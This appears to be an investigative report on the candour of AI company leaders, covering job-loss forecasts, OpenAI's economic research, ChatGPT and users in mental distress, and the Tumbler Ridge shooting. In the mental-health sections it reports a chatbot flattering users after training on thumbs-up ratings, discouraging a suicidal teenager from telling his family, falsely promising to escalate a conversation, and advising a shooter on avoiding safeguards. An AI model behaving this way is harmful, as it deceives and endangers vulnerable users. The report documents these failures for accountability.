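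Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had made the boldest forecast with a deadline. In February 2026 he said that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months. Mousicos reports that he clarified this on a podcast in June, saying he expected AI to help such workers with their tasks, not replace their roles altogether. He could fairly say that a job is more than a list of tasks, but "fully automated" is a strange way to describe help, and he took about four months to correct the impression.

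In June, Amodei returned to his warnings in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that there was "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be an intrinsic property of the technology. In a footnote, he doubted that the Jevons paradox would protect workers, because AI might advance too fast for the usual adjustments to keep up. He explained that he had warned about job loss to give governments and businesses time to adapt. He proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for companies that keep their staff and, if losses proved large and permanent, long-term income support.

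The May remarks and the June essay are compatible, since the remarks described what companies could do with AI and the essay described what might happen anyway. But a bank executive who heard only the remarks about 90% of a job would not have learned that Amodei doubted the mechanism behind them.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast or comment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2030 at the latest |
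| June 2025 | Altman | Many jobs will go, but people will find new things to do | None |
| February 2026 | Suleyman | AI will fully automate white-collar tasks | August 2027 at the latest |
| May 2026 | Amodei | The part of a job left to people could expand to fill it | None |
| May 2026 | Altman | No "jobs apocalypse" of the kind some rivals describe | None |
| June 2026 | Suleyman | AI will help with tasks, not replace whole roles | None |
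| June 2026 | Amodei | "A decent possibility" of lasting job loss | None |

None of the statements from May and June 2026 has a deadline, so they will be much harder to prove wrong than the forecasts they replaced. Amodei's June essay is as grave as his 2025 interview, but it has no unemployment figure or date.

### New evidence, share sales or public anger

Commentators have offered three explanations for the change of tone. The Wall Street Journal asked whether the leaders now understood AI's role at work better or wanted to win back a public that was turning against AI. Rogelberg pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares.

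New evidence could explain Altman's admission. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people in the jobs most exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Stanford researchers had found that unemployment had risen since 2023 mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). On the job site Indeed, openings for software engineers were up more than 18% in a year, while openings overall had fallen 4.3%.

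Layoffs, however, suggested that AI was displacing workers. Rogelberg reports that technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by late May, close to the 124,000 cut in all of 2025. Meta, Amazon and Snap were among the companies citing AI. But Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient explanation for any cut, and that companies also lay people off to pay for AI. On balance, Altman had good grounds for saying that fewer entry-level jobs had disappeared than he had feared, but weaker grounds for adding that no jobs apocalypse was coming, because a quiet year is little evidence of what much better models will do.

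The share sales fit Altman's timing well. The week before his interview, Reuters reported that OpenAI would file confidentially for a sale within weeks, and an earlier report had put its possible valuation at $1 trillion. But the sales are a poor explanation for what Suleyman and Amodei said. Microsoft has been listed for decades, so Suleyman had no such sale to prepare for, and Amodei became more alarming between May and June while preparing for one. It is also unclear which tone would raise a share price, since investors might pay more for a product that could replace much of every company's payroll.

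Public anger best explains why the statements came so close together. Amodei, Altman and Suleyman all softened their tone within about five weeks, and The Next Web's *Big Tech spent two years warning AI would take your job* reports that Jeff Bezos, speaking in Paris within days of Altman, predicted a labour shortage. Official data build up gradually and don't usually change several people's minds at once. Amodei's June essay also gives some evidence from inside the industry. He wrote that people in the industry had come to treat public worry as a PR problem for which AI needed "better marketing", a view he rejected. He named nobody and did not say that Altman or Suleyman shared the view.

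At least some people at both companies still seemed to take the danger seriously. In the week of Altman's interview, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. The Deep View's *OpenAI prepares for AI’s economic shock* reports that OpenAI's foundation was putting $250 million into preparing workers and governments for economic disruption. This spending suggests that not everyone there believed the danger had passed, although it could also be insurance against a disaster they thought unlikely.

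Altman probably had more than one reason. The data justified part of what he said, and he had a business motive to say it cheerfully. Only a private remark from that spring could show whether he was still more worried than he sounded, and none has become public.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI also employs economists to study how its products affect work, and one of them, Tom Cunningham, left in frustration in September 2025. He had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the non-profit AI evaluator he later joined. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a report by the magazine WIRED that Cunningham, in a farewell message to colleagues, described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

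Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings that showed AI harming the economy, and that at least one other member of the team had left. An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI, also speaking anonymously, said the company was increasingly publishing work that made its technology look good. One published example was a finding that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day.

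Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in a message to staff that WIRED saw. "My POV on hard subjects is not that we shouldn't talk about them," he wrote. But he said that because OpenAI was the leading company putting AI into the world, it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes". Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish research on such subjects.

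Kwon's message could be read generously as asking the economists to help fix the problems they found, or it could mean that a problem needed a solution before publication. If managers took it the second way, they would hold back the worst findings longest, since nobody has a ready answer to large-scale unemployment.

OpenAI denied suppressing anything. Its spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. This does not answer the accusation, because a larger research programme can still leave out unwelcome results. Chatterji's reporting line makes the accusation more plausible. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he reports to Chris Lehane, the global affairs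 chief, who made his name in political damage control. Economists who report to the person responsible for a company's reputation might reasonably worry about how he will receive bad news.

None of these accounts identifies a study that managers blocked, what it found or who blocked it, so the case against OpenAI lacks its most important evidence. The accounts have also made the language harsher as they repeated it. Landymore paraphrases "advocacy arm" as "propaganda arm", and in his headline Cunningham says that the company is "hiding the truth", which goes well beyond anything he has been quoted as saying.

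Before Cunningham, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had listed wanting "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for leaving. His *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* also calls the company an exciting place for many kinds of work, so he was hardly trying to damage it. Two researchers on different teams, a year apart, found it hard to publish there. That makes some understatement in OpenAI's economic research likely, but doesn't show how much.

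Altman told Comyn in May 2026 that it was better to err towards "too much transparency and occasionally being wrong". If WIRED's sources are right, OpenAI was not following that principle eight months earlier.

### Anthropic's head of economics and the missing unemployment

Anthropic's economists were calmer about jobs than its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, posted an essay on X explaining why AI had not increased unemployment. He wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among others. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the essay as a rebuttal of Amodei.

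The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn’t Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026) reads out much of the essay. McCrory argued that any effect on unemployment should be visible by now, because a fifth of US firms already used AI in at least one part of their business. He thought none had appeared because AI still needs skilled people to direct it and catch its mistakes. He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude systematically handles every task.

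McCrory's essay is good evidence of what Anthropic's economists believed, because it summarises 18 months of the company's research, some of it on usage data that outsiders can't see. It is not a leak, however, and his X profile states that his views are his own. If there is a gap between what the company said and what it believed, it is that the chief executive overstated the risk to jobs, giving warnings graver than his own experts' findings.

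Anthropic's official documents show a small version of that gap. In June, alongside Amodei's essay, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework with plans for unemployment of about 5%, for unemployment of about 10%, and for a still more disruptive future. It opens with evidence that employment growth has been weaker for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations, citing a study by McCrory and a colleague. The opening leaves out that the same study found no worsening of unemployment among exposed workers. Anthropic did admit in the framework that it could not forecast AI's capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead, a more modest position than Amodei took in his 2025 interview.

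Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a senior employee contradict the impression its chief executive had given. But this was an easier test than OpenAI faced, because companies that sell AI to employers risk little from research showing that it doesn't put people out of work.

McCrory acknowledged a weakness in his reassurance. He found suggestive evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but thought high interest rates, the unwinding of the pandemic boom and trade wars might be responsible. He noted that the slowdown was consistent with *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

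US employers in general had been hiring and firing few people, and McCrory pointed out that such a market is hardest on people starting their careers, with or without AI. Trace Cohen, a commentator quoted by The AI Daily Brief, thought AI's real impact might show up first in hiring, through fewer junior roles and slower replacement of people who leave. Both explanations could be true, and the figures McCrory cited don't distinguish between them.

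A hiring slowdown may not show up in the statistic McCrory relied on. US statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job in accounting does not count as an unemployed accountant. If she takes work in a shop, she does not count as unemployed at all. McCrory's result is therefore compatible with harm to young people, who were the main subject of Amodei's forecast.

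### Why a quiet 2026 does not refute a forecast for 2030

McCrory described the labour market in mid-2026, while Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030. Suppose, for illustration, that AI had added 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by mid-2026 and that the effect doubled every six months. Economists could not distinguish that initial increase from ordinary fluctuations in the unemployment rate. By mid-2027 the effect would be 0.4 points, still easy to attribute to something else. By the end of 2029 it would be 12.8 points, bringing unemployment to about 17% when added to today's rate, well within Amodei's range. No study supports that rate of doubling, but the 2026 data don't rule it out.

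The Argument, an online magazine, explains that monthly jobs figures show what happened but not why, and that economists often have to wait for more data before they can isolate a cause.

The fast end of Amodei's range, one year, passed in May 2026 without anything like 10% unemployment, which counts against that part of his forecast. Each further year without much effect on employment should also lower confidence in the rest, because a collapse in office work would probably show some early signs. Economists have overestimated threats to jobs before. Anthropic's labour-market study cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, yet most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

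McCrory and Amodei may disagree more about what happens as AI improves than about the present. A Carnegie Endowment paper traces the wider dispute to disagreement over when AI will complete many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. McCrory left both questions open in the long run, writing that AI might soon develop its own successors and that displacement could still come. He was firmer about the near term. Lichtenberg reports that he predicted AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by the following summer. If he is right, Amodei's forecast will then have less than three years left to come true.

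## OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT users in mental distress

OpenAI could have found out how ChatGPT was affecting its users' mental health, because it holds their conversations. In early 2025, though, it was not searching them for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

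Some staff had worried about vulnerable users for years. In 2020, OpenAI's technology powered Replika, an AI companion app, and many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI's statements in 2025 were honest.

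In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use it more. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it.

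### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained that it flattered them absurdly, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

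The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, published on 2 May. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during training a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and the model learns to produce more of the answers that score well. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so OpenAI thought the new signal, along with other changes, had weakened the one that limited sycophancy.

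The post also explains why the company released the model anyway. The results looked good in its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it was already researching emotional reliance on chatbots. It gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

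Within a week of the withdrawal, OpenAI disclosed that it had overruled its own experts, which companies seldom volunteer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries largely confirm its account but add a commercial detail from four employees, who said that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily to the new version, which staff called HH. In its post, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things such trials measure but did not say that this version had improved them.

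The two accounts also differ on what the testers said. OpenAI said the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy "for a while", so both accounts may refer to the same conversations. If the channel was about HH and existed before the release, OpenAI understated how specific the warning had been.

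ChatGPT still flattered users after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company restored a version from late March and described its responses as "more balanced". That was true in comparison with the withdrawn update, but someone who read only the company's post would have thought the problem was over. Altman had been franker on X, where he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he was including the restored version. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it.

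### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family, and in its last messages it gave him practical instructions. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the release of HH, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

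His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They alleged that its automated systems had flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no human had stepped in. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

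If the figures are right, OpenAI's computers held ample evidence that Adam was in danger. But automated flags that nobody reads don't affect what leaders believe, so the flags support a charge of negligence better than one of dishonesty.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, which described safeguards it hoped to improve and disclosed that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. After the suit, the company also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This admission was candid, since the Raines' lawyers could use it against the company, but it came late for parents whose children were already having such conversations. No public document shows when OpenAI discovered the weakness, so it is unclear whether the company had been keeping quiet about it.

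### Altman's October announcement

On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions because it had new tools and had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues". Fortune (2025) reports that he said ChatGPT had been "restrictive" and "less enjoyable" since the company responded to criticism over mental health, and promised a version that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o". Verified adults would also be able to have erotic conversations with it. A later Fortune (2025) article reports that, after an outcry, he said OpenAI was not weakening its mental-health safeguards and was "not the elected moral police of the world".

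Independent evidence suggested that OpenAI had made the problem less severe. In August it had released GPT-5, which was less quick to agree with users and pushed back against delusions. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT lab also found that it had improved, except in how it responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses mattered for Altman's plan, because a friendlier ChatGPT could encourage longer conversations and stronger attachment.

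The company was also worried about losing users. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

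It isn't known whether Turley wrote this before or after Altman's announcement. His message is good evidence that OpenAI had a business motive for making ChatGPT friendlier, but not that Altman doubted his own claim. Altman did tell the public that many people disliked the safer version. He would have been more candid if he had added that the company had a target for winning them back.

### How many users show signs of distress

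Thirteen days after Altman's post, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people were affected. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates as percentages of weekly ChatGPT users. Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The third column of the table multiplies each percentage by that number, so 0.15% becomes 1.2 million people.

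| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Desired answers in hard tests, August and October models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

Because one person can show several of these signs, the total is somewhere between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people a week. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since some would have been suicidal or psychotic without it, and the post includes no comparison with the general population.

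To find such conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what they look like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety team then analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI's taxonomy ranks an isolated delusion as less severe than psychosis or mania, so the 0.07% may leave out people who hold one dangerous false belief but otherwise seem well.

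Rare events are hard to count because even a low rate of false alarms can produce as many false cases as real ones. Suppose that 1,000 in every million users are in danger and the system detects 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other users, it adds 999 people, and the estimate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate of 0.10%. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, the estimate is 0.10%, which is right. If it kept that lower false-alarm rate but detected only half the people in danger, the estimate would be 0.06%.

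OpenAI explained this problem in a footnote and warned that its estimates might "change materially". But it did not publish how often its system misses real cases or raises false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether 1.2 million is too high or too low.

OpenAI also estimated in the post that ChatGPT answers falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common than with the 15 August version of GPT-5. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed on which answers were undesirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so those judgements are quite noisy.

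The scores in the last column of the table come from new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, so the August model was bound to do badly and almost any new model would have done better. Clinicians also saw an improvement, but the jump from 27% to 92% is weak evidence of how much safer ordinary conversations had become.

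### Steven Adler's demand for proof

That same week, Steven Adler, who spent four years at OpenAI and led its product safety team in 2021, criticised Altman's claim in a New York Times opinion piece. In *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, Tangermann quotes him as writing that people "deserve more than just a company's word" and adding, "Prove it." Adler called the new figures a "great first step" but complained that OpenAI had given none from earlier months for comparison. He wanted regular reports, perhaps quarterly. His article, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, points out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other kinds of safety.

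He was right that a single figure can't show a trend. Finding signs of suicidal planning in 0.15% of users would be good news if the figure had been 0.3% in the spring, but alarming if it had been 0.05%. Even a trend would be ambiguous, because more people in crisis might turn to ChatGPT if it became better at helping them, and fewer might if they preferred a rival. To judge Altman's claim, outsiders would need to know how often ChatGPT makes a crisis worse, as well as how many of its users are in one. OpenAI had compared ChatGPT's old and new answers, but it wrote the standards itself and used conversations nobody else could see.

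Adler had examined one such case in detail. With Allan Brooks's permission, he read more than a million words of the conversations in which ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The tools could therefore recognise the problem, but this doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI was using them on the conversations when they took place in May 2025. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally". Although Adler is a critic of OpenAI, he wrote in his opinion piece that he believed it wanted its products to be safe.

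In their investigation a month later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These numbers are a minimum, because reporters can only count the cases that reach them. Mental-health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. Both that range and OpenAI's 0.07% could be correct, since the range covers everyone who might be vulnerable and OpenAI counted only users who showed signs of an emergency in a particular week.

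### Lawsuits and new data since November 2025

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. According to PolitiFact, it argued in court that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken the company's terms of use, which forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. The first argument is about what caused his death, and a court will have to weigh it. The second does little to show that OpenAI was candid, because parents who read that rule would not learn that the safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

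OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the Raines' complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats. The company had filed the transcripts under seal to protect sensitive material, so outsiders could not check this claim. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts secret.

Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered courts to handle 13 cases together (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The later plaintiffs include adults, including a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360,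 *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed the lawsuits against OpenAI that bear most directly on candour. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. The complaints also cover violence and children's data. The states cite whistleblowers and other insiders as a sign that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, which is a charge of carelessness rather than understatement.

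The California cases may eventually show what OpenAI's leaders knew, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question executives under oath. The judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and Swift expected the litigation to last for years.

In May 2026, OpenAI published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, which introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It also reported that safe responses in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm had "improved by 50%" in internal tests. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

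This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, because a score above 95% cannot rise by half. Either the company used a harder test in 2026 or its models had got worse since the earlier estimate, and OpenAI does not say which in the post. The post also contains no new estimate of how many users show signs of distress.

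In *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, Windows Central reported knowing of no earlier disclosure of this kind by an AI company of OpenAI's size, though other chatbot makers may publish something comparable. By that standard, the October figures were candid. OpenAI published them even though it must have expected headlines about a million suicidal users.

Altman's claim that the company had mitigated the problem deserves less credit. It was probably true in part, but he made it while announcing a friendlier product, and the evidence that followed came from tests that only OpenAI could run. A second set of figures would not be enough to confirm the claim, because the company has warned that its methods will change and that later measurements may not be comparable. OpenAI could address this by also applying the new method to a sample of old conversations and letting outside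 researchers check both sets of results.

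## Violence and child safety decisions inside OpenAI and Meta

Two internal decisions at OpenAI and Meta about the risk of physical or sexual harm to users and the people around them have become public. OpenAI's leaders chose not to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people, and staff at Meta approved rules that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

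### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, she had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and the company closed her account.

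An OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that the company had considered calling the police. She said it reported users only if they posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that Van Rootselaar's activity had not met that standard. The company also said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

A threat can be credible without being imminent, so decisions depend heavily on how reviewers apply the word "imminent". In a letter to the Canadian government after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). This suggests that reviewers had previously looked for these details, which somebody could easily leave out while fantasising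 about a shooting for days.

The employees' disagreement is known only from the Journal's unnamed sources, and later accounts differ. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the dozen staffers made the decision themselves. The province of British Columbia claims in a lawsuit that Altman was among the leaders who overruled the safety team. But *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the Journal's account.

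According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mother Jones (2026), in late April 2025, after a mass shooting at Florida State University, the company found an account believed to be the suspect's and gave the information to police. So when staff met in June, OpenAI already knew that a ChatGPT user could become a shooter, although that did not tell them whether Van Rootselaar would.

It is also unclear whether a report would have saved anyone. British Columbia argues that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack, but the police already knew the attacker. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them.

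### What OpenAI told the public and the Canadian government

When OpenAI closed the account, the public could not see the rule it was applying. The company published an outline two months later, in August 2025. Mother Jones quotes the company as saying that a small team reviews users who are planning to harm others, and that if the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, "we may refer it to law enforcement". The outline accurately described what had happened in June, but readers could not tell from it how often OpenAI made such referrals, or that its staff had recently disagreed over one.

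OpenAI contacted the RCMP two days after the attack. It had met provincial officials the day before, and The Post Millennial, a partisan outlet, quotes a government statement that the company did not tell any member of government it had potential evidence. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, since the statement does not show that its representatives at the meeting knew the attacker had used ChatGPT, and the police were the right people to receive the evidence.

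The public learned of the closed account from the Journal later that month. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, then summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and came away disappointed. In her letter two days after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in June, but she did not mention that some employees had wanted to call the police. Anyone who read only the letter would have thought the review was routine. Her omission is a mild understatement, since the Journal had already reported the disagreement.

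The letter was candid in other respects. O'Leary admitted that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its current rules. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account. OpenAI had a system meant to catch banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds at which the automated system flags violent conversations.

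O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had previously closed, including Van Rootselaar's. She did not say when they took effect or whether anyone had reviewed the closed accounts under them. In March, Solomon asked Altman to re-examine every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

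Altman apologised in an April letter to the local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". A company spokesperson declined to add to the apology, and OpenAI has still not said publicly which leaders made the decision.

### The dispute over the chat records

Families of the victims sued OpenAI in California in April 2026, and British Columbia also sued in September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company had refused the province's request for the shooter's conversations. In a statement that day, OpenAI said it was committed to "working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials".

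OpenAI was helping the police, but "collaboratively" does not describe its dealings with British Columbia's privacy commissioner. The commissioner had been asking since February for information about OpenAI's policies and about ChatGPT's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. OpenAI then exercised its right to challenge the order in court, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

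Some of the conversations leaked anyway. In the autumn, the magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding its safeguards and had responded warmly to her interest in weapons (Owen, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason for some caution. In early December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the records released with most redactions removed. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that she rejected OpenAI's argument that federal communications privacy law applied.

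The conversations from June 2025 should help outsiders judge whether "not imminent" was a reasonable reading. The second account's conversations could be worse for OpenAI's reputation, but they took place later, so they can't show what the company's reviewers knew in June.

### The privacy case against wider reporting

If a looser rule led OpenAI to report one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users each week, police would receive 8,000 reports a week. Nearly all would be about people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell and would never shoot anyone. Some would have armed officers at the door because of something they typed in private. Michael German, a former FBI agent who now campaigns for civil liberties, told Mother Jones that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms", and that police have often responded badly to the reports they do receive. Wider reporting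 could therefore harm many innocent people while still failing to identify those who go on to kill.

The law professor Michael Geist (2026) fears in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the duty would also spread, because emails, text messages and stored documents pass through technology companies too. If a chatbot company must report alarming words to the police, it is hard to see why an email provider should not, and companies would then be watching almost everything people write. Users with violent thoughts they don't want to act on might stop confiding in anyone. Geist argues that we should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, not by what we learned eight months later. OpenAI does fairly well on that test, since it noticed the account, had people review it and applied its rule.

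This is a strong argument against a law with a low threshold for reporting. It is less convincing as a defence of the decision in June, because reporting one account that several employees had read and found alarming is very different from reporting thousands that software has flagged. Closing the account also gave little protection, because Van Rootselaar opened another. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's own risk.

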